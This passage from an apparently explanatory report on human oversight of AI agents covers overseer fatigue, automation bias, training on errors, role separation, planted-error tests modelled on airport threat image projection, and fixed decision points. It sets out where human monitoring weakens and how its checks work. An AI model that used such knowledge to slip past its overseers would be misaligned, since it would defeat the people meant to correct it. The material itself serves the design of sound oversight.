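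An agent that runs for 12 hours needs more than one overseer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend sharing long or high-stakes runs among several people, so each has to brief the next. According to one working group in Langer and colleagues' seminar report, a person who supervises self-driving cars remotely should know the type of vehicle, where it is, why it needs help and what the options are before taking over. In the earlier database example, a handover note would have to mention that the comparison of the two tables timed out at step 19.

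Having two people check the same item doesn't reliably prevent errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites conflicting studies on whether a second searcher reduces the tendency to miss rare targets. None of this evidence concerns shift changes, and nobody appears to have tested rotation or shared shifts on people overseeing AI agents.

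### Training on errors

Letting people experience a system's failure may work better than just telling them that it can fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults that the system missed, while others only heard that this might happen.

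Participants who had experienced missed alarms during training were less complacent about alarms afterwards and overlooked fewer faults, but they were just as likely as the others to accept a wrong diagnosis. The training helped with the kind of error it had included, so overseers who need to catch both silent failures and confident wrong answers should probably practise on both.

The 2010 review was more pessimistic, concluding that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. More recently, the Pakistani doctors who had received 20 hours of AI training still followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output. Training may still reduce errors, as it did for missed alarms, even if it can't eliminate them.

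Seeing errors can also make people warier without making them better at judging outputs. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people did a diagram-making task in which they could use generative AI that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the AI less, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The participants were choosing whether to use AI rather than overseeing it, and their lower use does not show that they could spot which outputs were wrong. Training for overseers should therefore include correct outputs as well as errors, and measure how many correct outputs people reject.

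*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, an article about AI in breast imaging, recommends building training around the most common errors. It describes sessions in which senior trainees present selected mistakes to junior ones for discussion. An organisation could do the same with failures its overseers missed. The article presents the idea as a proposal, not a tested method.

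### Practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues also want overseers to do the underlying task regularly without AI, so that somebody in the organisation still understands it well enough to judge the results. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether people lose skill when they work with AI, but unaided practice would be a sensible precaution if it takes little time. If each of the 20 reviewers at the invented company practised for an hour a week, it would take 4% of their attentive time.

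The best support for regular practice comes from airport security. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies in which screening officers needed computer-based training when they started and at intervals afterwards to reach and keep a high detection rate. International regulations require both initial and recurrent training. The studies show that inspection skills have to be maintained, but not that an hour without AI each week would be enough. Nobody appears to have tested such practice on people who oversee AI.

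### Separating reviewers from those who gain by approval

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. For example, a product manager whose bonus depends on a Friday launch has a reason to approve the release. They also want employers to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. At the invented company, a reviewer has five attentive hours a day and needs three minutes per item, so a target of 150 items a day would leave her only two minutes for each.

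Of these measures, this one has the least direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues base it on Sterz and colleagues' argument that an overseer must want to do the job well. The airport and mammography studies did not vary who gained from a decision, and no published experiment appears to have done so with people overseeing AI systems.

A drawback of using independent reviewers is that they may have to ask why a certain file matters, whereas the developer who set the agent its task already knows. A developer from another team might be a reasonable compromise, because she understands code but doesn't gain from the launch.

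### Planted errors

Airport software regularly adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the officer whether she caught it. This is called threat image projection, and many countries require it. In the United States, officers whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take remedial training.

Such tests may also make people better at finding real targets. In experiments by Becker and colleagues, students searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and gave feedback on those, students found more Ts in the ordinary displays without more false alarms. The benefit seemed to come from making targets feel more common, not from the feedback alone.

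But it barely extended to other targets. When students had to look for both T and O, they improved mainly on the letter that the researchers had planted more often. An overseer who keeps finding planted passwords may get better at noticing passwords but not at noticing that an agent has misunderstood its task. The planted errors also have to look real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that some projected threats contain visible flaws or appear in implausible places, which could make the method less effective.

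Researchers have used planted errors to measure how well people check AI. *EduPanel* (2026) showed experts AI ratings of teaching videos, some with planted errors. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Yet they revised their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a planted error (21%) than after seeing a correct AI rating (17%). Anthropic's test with a dangerous command also used a planted error to measure checking, but neither study tested whether planting errors regularly keeps overseers alert for months.

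A small number of planted errors is a poor basis for judging an individual reviewer. With 20 planted errors, a reviewer who catches 80% in the long run could easily catch from 13 to 19, and one who catches 60% could catch from 8 to 16, so a score of 15 fits both. The airport officers in the group with longer sessions saw an average of 287 planted threats each over the four months, which allows a much more precise estimate.

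Planted errors must also do no harm if the reviewer misses them, or finds them and stops looking for real ones. In the airport study, colleagues rescreened every bag that had received a fictitious threat, in case the officer had found the fake gun and overlooked a real knife. Software must never run a planted command to delete files.

### How much should depend on attention

All of these measures are meant to keep people attentive, and researchers disagree about how far oversight should rely on attentiveness. Mitchell and colleagues want to support the overseer. Their best argument is that agents are built to handle tasks nobody has specified step by step, so nobody can list every possible failure beforehand, and someone has to judge unexpected actions as they arise. They also point out that breaks, rotation, role separation and planted errors don't depend on the overseer noticing her own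 fatigue, so they can still work when her judgement is slipping.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better training of AI systems won't make this vigilance unnecessary, because such training often relies on people's ratings of the system's output, which are less reliable when the raters are tired. Their argument is weaker for training that uses objective checks, such as whether a program runs correctly, but those checks cover only part of what an overseer has to judge.

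In *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) propose setting in advance the points where a person must decide. They argue that people become less vigilant when a system is reliable, which is also when organisations most want to use it. In their view, training and better interfaces cannot solve this problem, and making the system more reliable makes it worse.

Lehle and Kaesmayr give the example of researchers sorting passages of interview text into categories. An AI agent may suggest categories, but a person has to choose the background knowledge it uses, accept or reject each category, and check the finished set with other people. The software blocks a second agent from applying the categories until somebody has recorded that check. Lehle and Kaesmayr call these steps "non-delegable" because human judgement defines what doing them well means, however capable the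 agent becomes. A hiring tool might similarly be unable to score applicants until a person has written down what counts as relevant experience. That person makes the decision once, while rested, instead of correcting its effects in hundreds of scores.

The design also doesn't rely on the agent's account of its own reasoning. But people can still make compulsory decisions carelessly, especially if the agent suggests 60 categories. Even if a person defines experience well, the tool may still misread a CV afterwards. Lehle and Kaesmayr have not tested the design and present it as a complement to monitoring.

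The evidence supports part of Lehle and Kaesmayr's case, which is about people supervising a system that usually behaves well. The testers who let dangerous commands through were doing that kind of work. Attention does not always fail, since the mammogram readers kept finding cancers through long sessions, but they were searching for cancer themselves rather than supervising a system.

Gaube and colleagues propose that different people monitor individual outputs, long-term performance and compliance with the rules. This helps because a single reviewer can't see some failures, however alert she is. For example, a recruiter who sees 30 applications may find every rejection defensible, while a colleague with figures for 3,000 can see that the tool rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones. The recruiter can also report doubts that she lacks the time or authority to resolve.

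To make such arrangements explicit, Gaube and colleagues created a template that records who monitors what, which signals they receive, when they should act and what they can change. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a gap in the plan, because two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They did not measure whether teams that use the template catch more failures. They also warn that oversight can create an illusion of control and turn individual overseers into scapegoats. For systems of many interacting agents, they accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible and that people may have to rely more on limits set before deployment.

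The three approaches can be combined, and fixed limits can free up reviewers' attention for the remaining items. Suppose that 600 of the invented company's 2,000 daily items are requests to send files outside the company. If software allows requests to addresses on an approved list and blocks all others, without human review, reading the other 1,400 items takes 70 hours and 14 reviewers instead of 20, plus some time to maintain the list. Article 14 doesn't limit how many items one person may review in a day, so the company has to set that limit itself.
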